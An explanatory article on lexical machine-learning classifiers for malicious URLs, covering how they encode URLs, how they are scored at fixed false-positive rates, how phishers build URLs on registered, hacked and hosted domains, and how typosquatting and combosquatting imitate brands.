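# Crafted, Generated and Squatted URLs Against Lexical Malicious-URL Classifiers

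## What does a URL classifier look at, and how is it scored?

A URL (uniform resource locator) is the text address of a page or file on the web. Criminals spread URLs that lead to counterfeit login pages (phishing), malware or scams, and browsers, mail services and security firms try to stop people from opening them. The oldest defence is the blacklist, a list of addresses already reported as malicious. Blacklists rarely flag legitimate sites, but they miss malicious URLs that nobody has reported yet. Researchers and companies therefore train machine-learning models to classify unreported URLs. One kind, the lexical classifier, labels a URL malicious or benign using only its characters and words, without visiting the page or looking up records about it.

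Attackers choose the characters that a lexical classifier examines. They can register a misspelling of a known name (typosquatting), join a known name to another word (combosquatting), replace a letter with a look-alike character (a homoglyph), or use a generative model to write URLs in bulk. A classifier learns from URLs collected earlier, and the new ones may not resemble them. How much this reduces detection depends on the classifier's input, and the published figures depend heavily on how a test counts mistakes.

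### The parts of an address

Here is an invented URL:

`https://examplebank.login.example.com/account/verify-id?session=48213`

The scheme, `https`, is the protocol a browser uses to fetch the page. The host name comes next and is easiest to understand from right to left. The top-level domain, `com`, is at the far right. Next to it is `example`, the name somebody registered under `com`. Together they form the registered domain, `example.com`, which is the part someone pays for and the only part of the URL that identifies the owner. Everything further left (`examplebank.login`) is the subdomain, where the owner can write anything at no extra cost. The owner also chooses the path, `/account/verify-id`, which points to a page on the site, and the query after the question mark, which passes a value to that page.

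So this address has nothing to do with a bank called Examplebank, unless the bank owns `example.com`. People who read from the left see the bank's name first. *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2020) gives a real example with the same structure, in which a payment company's full `.com` address appears in the subdomain of an unrelated registered domain.

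Many services let users publish pages under the service's own registered domain, which then identifies the hosting company but not the page's author. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) examined a month of phishing pages from August 2025 and found such hosts, including Vercel and Blogspot, among the most common domains.

### From characters to numbers

A classifier computes on numbers, so something has to turn the string into them. Much of the difference between classifiers lies in that step.

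The simplest approach is to count. The example has 69 characters, 5 digits, 3 dots and 1 hyphen, and its host name is 29 characters long. Many systems add the entropy of the string, a measure of how evenly the string spreads over different characters:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the string's characters that are $c$. The example comes to about 4.75 bits, while 69 characters that were all different would reach 6.11. A standard model such as a random forest (many decision trees that vote) then learns which combinations of counts go with malicious URLs. Counts ignore what the words are. Put any other eleven-letter name in place of `examplebank` and, entropy aside, every figure above stays the same.

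A bag of words records which words occur in a URL. The program cuts the URL at its punctuation, which here leaves `https`, `examplebank`, `login`, `example`, `com`, `account`, `verify-id`, `session` and `48213`. Every distinct word in the training data has its own position in a long vector, with a 1 if the URL contains the word and a 0 if it doesn't. The vector doesn't record the order of the words, so `login.bank.example` and `bank.login.example` yield the same bag, although they would have different owners (`.example` is a reserved ending that nobody can register under). Some systems keep separate dictionaries for the domain, the path and the top-level domain, which recovers part of the order.

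The other problem is the dictionary's size. *URLNet* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2018) reports 1.37 million distinct words in one million training URLs and 5.5 million in five million. About 90% of the words occurred only once, so a model can learn almost nothing from them. A word absent from the training data, as `examplebank` may well be, contributes nothing.

Character n-grams partly solve the problem of names missing from the training data by sliding a window of *n* characters along the text. With *n* = 3, `examplebank` becomes `exa`, `xam`, `amp`, `mpl`, `ple`, `leb`, `eba`, `ban` and `ank`. The first five are also all the trigrams in `example`, so an unseen name can still break into familiar pieces. This helps with small misspellings, and some earlier systems applied trigrams to the domain name for that reason.

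The next step was a neural network that learns its own patterns. *eXpose* (Saxe and Berlin, 2017) represents each of the 87 characters valid in URLs as a vector of 32 numbers, which are adjusted during training. Every URL is made 200 characters long, so the 69-character example gets 131 blanks in front and becomes a grid of 200 by 32 numbers. Filters then slide along the grid, 256 for each width from two to five characters, and each adds up its responses over the whole URL. A small classifying network turns the resulting 1,024 sums into a probability. A filter works like an n-gram that tolerates near matches, because characters with similar roles end up with similar vectors.

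Saxe and Berlin set eXpose's input length to 200 characters because about 95% of their strings fit. Longer URLs lose their beginning, where the host name is, so a URL with a long enough path could reach the network without its registered domain. eXpose also replaced every Unicode character with a lower-case `x`.

URLNet, built by Le and colleagues, cuts long URLs at the other end and has two branches. One is a character network with filters three to six characters wide. The other works on words and also treats each punctuation mark as a word, which makes the example a sequence of 19 items. The network represents a rare word by combining a shared "unknown" entry with a vector built from the word's characters, so `examplebank` still gets its own representation. Le and colleagues added the word branch partly to handle malicious URLs that copy a benign one with a minor change to a word. Similar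 spellings tend to produce similar filter outputs, so a character network may not distinguish the two URLs well.

Subword transformers split a URL into units between single characters and whole words in size. In *URLTran* (Maneriker, Stokes and colleagues, 2021), a tokenizer first cuts the URL into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and splitting the rest. In the paper's example, `login` becomes `log` and `in`, with a mark on `in` to show that it continues a word. `examplebank` would most likely split into `example` and `bank`, so it would share a piece with other URLs that contain `bank`. Then a transformer, a network that computes each piece's representation by weighing all the other pieces, produces one vector $x$ for the whole URL. A single linear layer turns that vector into a score, $s = Wx + b$.

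Maneriker and colleagues trained three versions of their classifier. One learned only from URLs, first by filling in hidden pieces (15% of the pieces at a time), then by classifying. The other two started from BERT and RoBERTa, language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and were trained directly to classify URLs. The BERT version performed best. Maneriker and colleagues suspected that the URL-only version had too little data and too few training rounds.

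### Why screen the URL alone

URL classifiers score the string mainly because this is much faster than loading and analysing the page, and Sabir and colleagues describe them as a first line of defence for that reason. URLTran took about 0.36 milliseconds per URL on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Dalton and colleagues allow a few hundred milliseconds for a real-time check, and they leave out details such as the domain's age and certificate status because looking them up takes too long.

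Fetching the page doesn't always work, because phishing pages vanish quickly, sometimes before a scanner reaches them. Some also use cloaking, which means they show a harmless page to visitors that look like scanners. Cloaking has no effect on a classifier that never requests the page. Some attacks, however, can't be detected by any URL classifier. *AURA* (2026), which describes an email-security system, points out that the whole deception may be in the text of the message, with an ordinary-looking link or no link at all.

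### Evasion and access

A classifier gives each URL a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Evasion happens when a malicious URL scores below the threshold and the classifier labels it benign. An attacker can cause this deliberately by altering an existing address (the seed URL) until it passes. The evasion rate, also called attack success rate or effectiveness, is the share of malicious or crafted URLs that get through. It depends on the threshold as well as the attack, since the same crafted URL may pass a detector with a high threshold and trigger one with a low threshold. An evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret when a paper doesn't report the threshold.

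It also matters how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how the score would shift with each change to the input. Black-box attackers don't have the internals. Some can submit URLs and use the verdicts to choose the next attempt, while others get no verdicts and rely on general knowledge of how phishing addresses look. Maneriker and colleagues tested URLTran on URLs altered without using its verdicts, and detection still dropped noticeably. A white-box result is closer to a worst case, but criminals seldom have a browser vendor's model weights, so an attack that works without verdicts is probably more worrying.

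### Scoring at a fixed false-alarm rate

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious URLs it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign URLs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. Researchers therefore usually report TPR at a fixed FPR, setting the threshold so that the detector flags only, for example, 0.01% of benign URLs.

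URLTran's evaluation used browsing data from Microsoft's Edge and Internet Explorer in the summer of 2019, with four weeks for training, one for tuning and one for testing. Roughly 1 URL in 50,000 in that traffic was phishing, but the test set had a much higher share, with 8,742 phishing URLs among 1,784,155, or 1 in 204. The evaluation compared URLTran with URLNet, retrained on the same data, and Texception, a 2020 system that also combined character and word networks.

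| Detector | Accuracy | Area under the curve | TPR at 0.01% FPR | Phishing URLs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texception | 99.66% | 0.9977 | 52.2% | 4,559 |
| URLNet | 99.45% | 0.9988 | 71.2% | 6,224 |
| URLTran, URLs only | 99.60% | 0.9992 | 81.9% | 7,156 |
| URLTran, from RoBERTa | 99.64% | 0.9992 | 82.1% | 7,174 |
| URLTran, from BERT | 99.67% | 0.9993 | 86.8% | 7,588 |
| Label everything benign | 99.51% | 0.5 | 0% | 0 |

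The last row is a calculation showing that a program that never raises an alarm would have higher accuracy than URLNet, so accuracy is not a useful measure here. The area under the curve (the chance that a random phishing URL scores above a random benign one) is little better at separating the systems, since all five real detectors score between 0.997 and 1. Only the TPR column shows that URLTran caught two-thirds more phishing than Texception.

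A classifier with a larger area under the curve can detect fewer malicious URLs at a low false-positive rate. Le and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hand-made features from five million URLs and tested it on ten million. With a plain bag of words, it reached an area of 0.939 and a TPR of 31.9% at 0.01% FPR. Adding every other feature they had (separate dictionaries, word pairs, trigrams, counts) raised the area to 0.974 but lowered the TPR to 20.4%. The full URLNet reached a TPR of 71.6% at the same FPR.

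Hand-made features are probably better than that result suggests. Saxe and Berlin found a much smaller gap at the same 0.01%, with 77% for their network, 76% for n-grams and 74% for expert features. At 0.1%, the network led by 84% to 78%. They fed the hand-made features into a neural network rather than a linear model, so part of URLNet's margin may come from the weak classifier it was compared with. Both tests also excluded URLs that only one to four blacklists had flagged, and those doubtful cases are likely the hard ones.

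### What the base rate does to an alarm

Someone who meets a warning wants to know how likely it is to be right. That share is the precision, and it depends on how common phishing is in the traffic. Writing $\pi$ for that base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

At the 2019 rate of 1 in 50,000, about 200 of every 10 million URLs are phishing. With a detection rate of 86.8% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, URLTran would catch about 174 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 15% of its alarms would be correct. Phishing was about 245 times more common in the test set, where about 98% of alarms at the same threshold would be correct.

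At this base rate, a higher TPR barely improves precision. URLNet's precision works out to about 12%, so URLTran's extra detection adds two or three percentage points. Only a lower FPR would raise precision much. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1 in 57,000 benign URLs and still catch as much phishing, but a stricter threshold always catches less.

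If a real service first removes addresses it already trusts, phishing may make up a larger share of the URLs that reach the classifier, although the remaining benign URLs are probably the harder ones to classify. Dalton and colleagues point out that the base rate also depends on the data source and on the other filters used with the model.

Dalton and colleagues also provide the more recent check on the arithmetic, using pages from July 2024 to December 2025. Their detectors are not lexical classifiers, because they read the page's HTML as well as its URL. When set to catch 90% of phishing pages, the best detector, a fine-tuned text model, had a precision of 0.97 with 24% of pages phishing, 0.54 at 1% and 0.09 at 0.05%. Even 0.05% is 25 times the rate in the 2019 browser data. Those precisions imply an FPR between 0.5% and 0.8%, far above the 0.01% at which URLTran caught nearly as large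 a share of phishing. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, but Dalton and colleagues removed some easy test pages and those that resembled training pages, and the URLTran paper reports no such step.

URLTran's numbers are historical, since they come from one summer's traffic and the rival systems date from 2018 and 2020. *From Past to Present* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists transformers, graph neural networks (which work on linked nodes instead of a string) and large language models as the newer families. *URL2Graph++* (2025) combines graph structure with characters and subwords in one model. Others fine-tune large language models on labelled URLs or prompt a general-purpose one for a verdict, as in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026).

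Some recent detectors still use the older lexical inputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Phishing Detection with Transformer-Based Semantic Features* (Al Faisal, 2025) feeds hand-made lexical features into the detector alongside RoBERTa's representation of the URL. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) begins with a lexical URL model, then adds a rule-based check that uses a ranking of popular domains and the number of character edits between two names.

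## How are real phishing URLs built?

A detector can only pick up what the phisher put into the URL, and how much of the URL a phisher writes depends on who controls the host. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domains that criminals register, separates three cases, in which phishers register their own domain, break into somebody else's website, or open an account with a service that gives each customer a subdomain. Link shorteners add a fourth case, since they put another address in front of the page's own.

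### What the phisher gets to write

Someone who registers a domain can write almost the whole string. An invented example:

`https://examplebank-verify.example/account`

A phisher can register any name that nobody else holds, such as `examplebank-verify`, and choose any subdomain, path and query. The phisher can put the brand's name in any of these parts, spell it correctly or slightly wrong, or leave it out. The ending must be a top-level domain that is on sale, and it often differs from the brand's own. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) found 37,533 domains that phishers had apparently registered to impersonate USPS, the US postal service. Of these, 41% ended in `.top`, where a name cost about a dollar.

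A hacked site leaves the phisher much less to write:

`https://oakstreetbakery.example/images/2019/signin.html`

An attacker who puts a phishing page on a bakery's web server by exploiting outdated software can't change the bakery's host name and chooses only the folder and file names. If the URL includes the impersonated brand's name, it will be in the path, for example as a folder called `examplebank`, but the page works just as well without it.

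With a free hosting service or website builder, the phisher writes the part in front of the service's name:

`https://examplebank-help.freesites.example/`

The service owns `freesites.example`, and every customer's address ends with it, so a brand word can only go in the subdomain or the path. Vercel, a hosting company, names each subdomain after the customer's project. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), an annual report by a consulting firm, describes hundreds of Vercel subdomains that phishers obtained containing the name of PancakeSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and at least one containing only generic words about a security check. Sometimes the phisher doesn't choose the subdomain. Pages stored on IPFS, a peer-to-peer storage network, reach ordinary browsers through gateways, and the address then contains a long identifier computed from the file. Interisle counted 7,898 such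 attacks in a year, 0.4% of the total.

A website builder's name in a URL is weak evidence either way, because legitimate customers' URLs contain it too. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022), two students checked a random sample of 5,000 suspected URLs from 17 website builders and confirmed 4,656 as phishing. Of those, 89% were at builders whose addresses end in `.com`. Learning to treat cheap top-level domains as suspicious does not help a classifier detect these `.com` URLs.

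A link shortener stores a long address and gives out a short one that redirects to it:

`https://short.example/4fT9x`

In a shortened link, the shortening service owns the host name and usually generates the code after the slash, although some services let the customer choose a word instead. The phisher chooses the destination, but the link doesn't contain it and usually doesn't contain a brand word either. The destination page is on a registered domain, a hacked site or a hosted subdomain. So a filter that scores the link in a message and one that scores the final address may be scoring strings with nothing in common.

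### How common each kind is

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counts 1,069,681 phishing attacks from April to June 2026 but doesn't split them by kind of host. APWG, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, is an industry association that collects reports from its members and the public.

For its 2025 report, Interisle reduced nearly four million phishing reports from APWG, OpenPhish, PhishTank and Spamhaus, covering May 2024 to April 2025, to 1,963,390 attacks, each of which is one phishing site aimed at one brand. About 70% of the attacks used domains that Interisle judged phishers had registered for the purpose, and 13% used subdomain providers. The other 17% used hacked sites or anything else. The yearly totals don't list link shorteners separately, and a count of phishing sites wouldn't capture them properly.

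The share of phishing attacks at subdomain providers changes quickly. It was 24% a year earlier, and Interisle attributes the fall almost entirely to fewer reports about Google's services, mainly Blogger. Ten providers accounted for 89% of these attacks, so one company's decisions can change the mix of URLs a detector receives. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026), a quarterly table on the site where Interisle publishes its data, gives a share of 7% for May to July 2026.

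Under three European country domains, by contrast, most phishing domains were probably hacked. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Phishing Attacks at ccTLD Scale*, Moura, Daniels and colleagues (2024) worked with the registries for `.nl` (the Netherlands), `.ie` (Ireland) and `.be` (Belgium). They took 28,754 phishing domains from the blocklist of Netcraft, a security company, and used the registries' records to find how old each domain was when Netcraft reported it. About 80% were at least seven days old, and therefore probably hacked. Raising the cutoff to 90 days made little difference for `.nl` and `.be`.

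Domain age varied with the company being impersonated. The `.nl` domains used against Dutch companies had a median age of 2.5 days, while those used against US companies had a median of nearly five years. APNIC's *ccTLD phishing characterization* (2024), a summary by one of the researchers, suggests that phishers buy Dutch-looking names to target a Dutch bank's customers, but gain little from a `.nl` name when impersonating a bank on another continent, so they use whatever site is easy to break into. Ireland's figures fit this explanation, since only people and businesses with a link to Ireland can register a `.ie` name, and the phishing domains there had a median age of seven and a half years.

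Two other counts are closer to Interisle's. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) puts presumably hacked domains at about 25% of phishing domains. Lim and colleagues collected domains from seven blocklists between July 2021 and October 2024 and classed 66.1% of them as registered for phishing.

| Source | Sample | Phishing domains judged registered for the purpose | Phishing attacks at subdomain providers |
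|---|---|---|---|
| Moura and colleagues | 28,754 domains in `.nl`, `.ie` and `.be`, 2013 to 2023 | about 20% | no figure |
| *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* | domains on blocklists, published 2022 | about 75% | no figure |
| Lim and colleagues | 689,492 domains, July 2021 to October 2024 | 66% | left out |
| Interisle | 1,542,922 domains, May 2024 to April 2025 | 77% | 13% |
| Cybercrime Information Center | 867,685 domains, November 2025 to January 2026 | 64% | 14% |
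| Cybercrime Information Center | 732,837 domains, February to April 2026 | 80% | 9% |
| Cybercrime Information Center | 1,129,248 domains, May to July 2026 | 81% | 7% |

### Why the counts disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study counts domains it can't classify. In *Phishing Landscape 2026*, the successor to Interisle's annual reports, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) count a phishing domain as hacked unless they have determined that a phisher registered it. The hacked category therefore includes domains they couldn't classify, which may explain the jump from 64% to 80% within one quarter in the table. The number of domains judged malicious rose by only 5%, while the number counted as hacked fell by about half, from about 308,000 to 145,000. Phishers might have abandoned half their hacked sites in three months, but a change in the feeds or in how many domains Interisle could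 classify seems at least as likely.

Lim and colleagues also label a domain as hacked if they don't classify it as registered for phishing, a decision they base mostly on the name. They classify a domain as registered for phishing if it contains a brand, resembles a brand, looks random, or belongs to a batch of similar names bought together. If a phisher registered a name made of two ordinary English words, it would probably be labeled hacked. The test for randomness uses a list of English words, so a hacked Dutch shop could be misclassified as registered for phishing. The results for `.top` suggest that registered domains are often mislabeled as hacked. Lim and colleagues label 36% of the phishing domains there as hacked, while Interisle labels 13% as hacked across all the newer generic endings, including `.top`.

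Their manual check was inconclusive. They looked up 1,000 of the domains they had labelled malicious in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found no record of 72.3%. Those domains may never have hosted a real site, or they may have hosted small sites that nobody archived. They didn't check a similar sample of the domains they had labelled hacked.

The age test used by Moura and colleagues can also mistake a phisher's own domain for a hacked one, because some phishers register a name and wait months before using it. But the test doesn't use the name, which is an advantage here. Earlier tools for telling hacked domains from ones that phishers registered do rely on names. COMAR, which Lim and colleagues credit with 95% accuracy, combines the registration date with features such as a brand name in the domain or path. If brand words help decide which domains are malicious, finding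 many brand words among the malicious ones isn't independent evidence about phishers.

The feeds also differ. Moura and colleagues compared Netcraft's list with APWG's over the same period. For `.nl`, APWG had 2,770 domains to Netcraft's 25,389, and most of APWG's were also on Netcraft's list. For `.ie`, the lists had 555 and 280 domains and only 26 in common. A share calculated from one list could easily be wrong for the other. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* raises the possibility that some blocklist providers have built methods that find registered domains better than hacked sites. If so, the feeds behind the high figures in the table consistently undercount hacked sites.

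Country domains also aren't typical of phishing as a whole. They made up 11% of the phishing domains in Interisle's 2025 data, while newer generic endings made up 51%. `.be` holds back roughly 30% of new registrations until the buyer proves their identity, which probably keeps many phishers' own domains out of the `.be` phishing count and raises the share of hacked ones.

Whether a study counts attacks or domains matters most for hosting services. Interisle found 256,026 attacks at subdomain providers, on 701 registered domains. Those attacks are 13% of all attacks, but the domains are less than 0.05% of phishing domains, so hosting services barely affect a count of domains. Lim and colleagues removed hosting services and popular sites from their list, which cut about 1,000 of its 690,502 domains.

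Counting URLs can also give some phishing sites too much weight, because one site can use a different link for every victim. APWG counts sites for this reason and notes that a single site may have thousands of URLs. In Lim and colleagues' data, domains containing a brand name outnumber random-looking domains by 1.3 to 1, but their URLs outnumber those of random-looking domains by 2.5 to 1. The ratio of brand-name to random-looking examples would therefore be about twice as high for a classifier trained and tested on raw URLs as for one trained and tested on domains.

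The 2026 quarterly figures are probably the best available guide to phishing worldwide today, though they likely undercount hacked sites. For a bank or mail service in a country like the Netherlands, the 80% figure may be more accurate.

### When the string holds no evidence

A lexical classifier always gives the same string the same score. If the intruder replaces an existing page on the bakery's site instead of adding one, the same URL is harmless one day and malicious the next, and the classifier has to flag it on both days or on neither. A new page at `/images/2019/page2.html` is almost as hard to classify, since thousands of legitimate sites have pages with similar names. Short links are similarly hard because their codes have no connection to the destination.

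It is possible to put a bound on the damage. Let $q$ be the share of phishing URLs whose strings look just like those of benign URLs. The classifier flags these at the same rate as it flags the benign ones, so

$$\text{TPR} \le (1-q) + q \cdot \text{FPR}$$

At an FPR of 0.01% the last term is negligible, so the best possible detection rate is about $1-q$. If the 17% of attacks that Interisle couldn't tie to a registered domain or a subdomain provider were all on hacked sites with neutral paths, no lexical classifier could catch more than about 83%. If the same held for the 80% of domains in the `.nl`, `.ie` and `.be` data that were old, the limit would be about 20%. Both calculations underestimate detection on hacked sites, because some intruders put a brand or a word like `signin` in the path. They overestimate it for the other attacks, because a registered domain can consist of ordinary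 words and a hosted subdomain can be meaningless.

### A ceiling for detectors that look for brands

Many detectors and people look for brand names that don't belong in a URL. Data from Lim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many phishing domains this approach can catch. They searched 689,492 phishing domains for the names of the 1,000 brands that phishers impersonated most, and found one in the domain or subdomain of 247,699, or 35.9%. (The paper's text gives 33.9%, but its counts yield the higher figure.) They also generated misspelled and altered versions of the top 200 brand names and searched for those.

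The altered names add very little. The paper doesn't report how many domains contain either a brand or an altered brand, but its totals set an upper limit. Of the 455,525 domains that met at least one test for malicious registration, 194,099 had random-looking names that matched neither a brand nor an altered brand. So at most 261,426 domains, or 37.9% of the phishing domains, can contain a brand in any form. A detector that relied on finding a brand in the host name would miss at least 62% of these phishing domains, even if it recognized every brand and misspelling on the two lists.

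That sample leaves out hosting services. With $s$ for their share of attacks and $b$ for the share of hosted attacks that put a brand in the subdomain, the ceiling becomes

$$R = (1-s)\cdot 0.38 + s \cdot b$$

Nobody has measured $b$ for all providers. At the 7% share of mid-2026, $R$ is 35% if no hosted page names a brand and 42% if all of them do. At the 24% share of 2023–24, the range is 29% to 53%. The formula mixes domains with attacks, but this hardly matters because Interisle counted only about 1.1 attacks per domain outside the hosting services.

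The 38% could be too low or too high. It rises to 46% if phishers now register 81% of the domains they use and 57% of those contain a brand, as in the sample from 2021 to 2024. It falls if some of the matches are accidental, for example if `shipping` was counted as a match for ING, a Dutch bank that phishers often impersonate. In `.nl` and `.be`, where perhaps a fifth of phishing domains are new, a brand detector that looks only at the registered domain could hardly catch more than 20% of them.

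These figures are all upper limits on recall and don't account for false alarms. Brands own many domains, and resellers, fan sites and news pages also use brand names in their URLs. To reach an FPR of 0.01%, a brand detector would have to ignore some of its matches, which would lower its recall below these limits.

A classifier that reads the whole URL can do better than this because it has other evidence to use. URLTran caught 86.8% of phishing URLs at that FPR in its 2019 test. Unless phishers named brands far more often then, it must have used something besides brand words in host names. The domain ending may be one such clue. In Interisle's data, the newer generic endings had 11% of all registered domains and 51% of phishing domains, so such an ending makes phishing about 4.6 times as likely. If 1 URL in 50,000 is phishing, that raises the rate to about 1 in 11,000, which is far too low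 to justify an alarm by itself but is useful in combination with other clues.

Phishers also buy names in batches, and a classifier that has seen one name from a batch may recognize others. Interisle estimates that 37% of phishing domains came from bulk registrations. Lim and colleagues, who also require the names to be similar, get 7.9%, so most bulk purchases may not leave a pattern that a lexical classifier can use.

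Random-looking names made up 28% of the domains collected by Lim and colleagues, who say that automated tools often fail on them because the names have no recognizable pattern. That may be too pessimistic, since character n-grams and entropy do respond to unusual strings, but many legitimate machine-generated host names are just as odd.

A classifier's training on domain endings can also go out of date within a year. Interisle found 9 phishing domains in `.xin` in its 2024 data and 42,724 in its 2025 data, most of them used in a scam about unpaid road tolls. A model trained on the 2024 data would have had almost no evidence linking `.xin` to phishing.

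## How do registered look-alike names imitate a brand?

More than a third of the phishing domains that Lim and colleagues collected had a correctly spelled brand name somewhere in the host name. Phishers can also alter the name, or put it in a part of the URL that they don't have to register. The survey *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (Khormali, Park and colleagues, 2020) groups most of these tricks together as domain name squatting, but a program that finds one kind can miss another completely. The examples below imitate an invented parcel company, Mailwren, whose real site is `mailwren.example`.

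### Five ways to borrow a name

Typosquatters register misspellings that someone might type by accident, such as `mailwern.example`, which swaps two neighbouring letters. They can then wait for people to mistype the address. *Seven Months’ Worth of Mistakes* (Agten, Joosen and colleagues, 2015) covers five kinds of typo: a missing dot after `www`, a missing letter, a doubled letter, two neighbouring letters swapped, and a letter replaced by one next to it on the keyboard.

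Bitsquatting depends on a hardware fault. `mailwreo.example` is one letter away from the real name, with `o` in place of `n`. Those keys are far apart on a keyboard, so few people would type it by mistake, but the letters' ASCII codes differ by a single bit. If a memory error flips that bit, a device requests the wrong site even though its user typed the right one.

Soundsquatting keeps the pronunciation of a brand name but changes its spelling, as in `malewren.example`. It can mislead someone who hears the address, for example from software that reads text aloud.

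Combosquatting adds text to an intact brand name, as in `mailwren-refund.example`. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017) requires that the name contain the whole trademark and that no ordinary typo could produce it. A user won't type `-refund` by accident, so the phisher has to show the victim a link.

In `mailwren.parcels.example`, the brand name is in the subdomain, which some researchers call target embedding. The registered domain, `parcels.example`, doesn't resemble Mailwren, so searching new registrations for the brand's name won't find it.

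A phisher can also register the brand's exact name under another top-level domain, or replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, which creates separate problems for classifiers.

### Why typos can be listed and combinations cannot

A list of Mailwren's possible typos is short. A domain name can use 37 different characters (26 letters, ten digits and the hyphen), and `mailwren` has eight letters. One edit deletes a letter, swaps two neighbours, substitutes a character or inserts one:

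$$\underbrace{8}_{\text{deletions}}+\underbrace{7}_{\text{swaps}}+\underbrace{8\times 36}_{\text{substitutions}}+\underbrace{9\times 37}_{\text{insertions}}=636$$

This counts some names twice, because an extra `m` before the first letter gives the same string as an extra `m` after it, and the same is true of every other letter. Removing the duplicates leaves 628 names. Four of those begin or end with a hyphen, which domain names can't do, so 624 remain. Each additional letter in a brand adds only about 75 more.

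Most of the 624 names are unlikely to be typing slips. Agten and colleagues used five models that generated 28,179 names for 500 popular sites, or about 56 per site. Bitsquatting also gives a short list. For Mailwren, 37 of the substitutions change a single bit and produce a valid name.

The number of possible names grows much faster when a phisher adds whole words to the brand. With a list of 10,000 words, a phisher can put one word before or after the brand, with or without a hyphen, for 10,000 × 2 × 2 = 40,000 names. Two added words can be arranged in three ways (both before, both after, or one on each side) and hyphenated in four, for 10,000² × 3 × 4 = 1.2 billion names.

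A computer can easily check 40,000 names, but buying them is expensive. Lim and colleagues put the price of a `.com` name at $6. At that price, Mailwren could register all the typos of its name for about $3,700 and all its one-word combinations for $240,000. Those totals cover only `.com`, one of more than a thousand endings.

The 40,000 names would still leave out most real combosquatting. Kintis and colleagues found that only 40% of combosquatting names add a single piece to the trademark. On average, about half of the pieces weren't dictionary words. No word list would contain all the fragments used in one credit-card scam, where each registered name cut the phrase "activate my credit card" short at a different letter and then added the bank's name.

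Combinations are much easier to recognise once they exist, because a program that sees `mailwren-refund` only has to look for `mailwren` inside it.

### Squatted names in DNS records

Kintis and colleagues measured combosquatting by searching 468 billion records from the domain name system (DNS), which computers query to find the server behind a name. About 13 billion records came from lookups by customers of the largest US internet provider, from 2011 to October 2015. The rest came from a project that sent its own queries from then until August 2016. The researchers took their trademarks mainly from the 500 most popular sites in the US. They removed brands that were too short or were common words, which left 246, and added 22 from politics and energy.

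Researchers found 2.7 million combosquatting names for 268 trademarks. On a given day, nearly 100 times as many combosquatting names were active as typosquatting names.

That ratio depends heavily on the definitions. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Tian, Jan and colleagues (2018) searched 225 million DNS records from September 2017 for imitations of 702 brands. They found 371,354 combosquatting and 166,152 typosquatting names, a ratio of only 2.2 to 1. They counted a name as combosquatting only if it had a hyphen, treated any added letter as a typo, and included brand names as short as BT. All three choices lower the ratio.

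In phishing, combinations seem to be far more common than typos. Tian and colleagues also checked 6,755 URLs from PhishTank, where users report phishing, and found 592 with a combosquatting name and 3 with a typosquatting one. The data from Lim and colleagues agree, since no more than about 2% of their phishing domains relied on an altered name alone. A larger share, 26.2%, matched one of 765,444 altered brand names, but their method also adds hyphens and extra letters at the front, so a match can still contain the brand spelled correctly.

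Few squatted names lead to phishing pages. Kintis and colleagues found 2.7 million squatted names, but only 21,173 of them were in their collection of blacklists, malware traces, spam traps and reports on targeted attacks. They also visited the sites and classified a sample of about 221,000 names by hand-labelling groups of similar pages. They judged 13% to be abusive, mostly because the sites used a trademark to sell their own goods. Phishing accounted for 0.9% of the abusive pages, or about 0.12% of the sample. Tian and colleagues used a different method and confirmed phishing on 1,175 of 657,663 squatted names, or 0.18%. Both studies probably underestimate how many names ever hosted phishing, since they would have missed pages that were cloaked or already gone.

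Typosquatters mostly make money from advertising. Agten and colleagues visited their 28,179 possible typos every day from April to October 2013. Of these, 17,172 had a working site at some point, and 13,526 were malicious for at least a day, counting pages that contained only advertisements as malicious. Those advertising pages made up half of all page visits, and scam pages made up 2.4%. The 500 target sites included three banks, but the researchers saw no phishing page imitating any of them.

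### How long the names last

Kintis and colleagues found that almost 60% of the abusive combosquatting names stayed in the DNS records for more than 1,000 days. They counted the days between the first and last lookup, which is often a poor guide to how long an attack lasted. A name can stay in the records long after the attack, for example if its owner parks it or a security firm takes it over and points it at a harmless server. Also, 9,472 of the 21,173 abusive names came from malware traces, and infected computers may keep contacting the same name for years.

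*An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of scam text messages that phone users reported, gives a shorter lifetime, with a median of 118 days across 5,854 scam domains. About 83% of the domains were still active after ten days.

Blacklists often add the names late. About 20% of the abusive combosquatting names reached a public blacklist almost 100 days after Kintis and colleagues first saw a lookup for them, and for malware feeds the figure was 30%. But more than half of the names in a security company's spam trap appeared there within a few days of their first lookup. These delays exclude abusive names that never reached any list. Tian and colleagues found that more than 90% of their confirmed phishing domains stayed off the main blacklists for at least a month.

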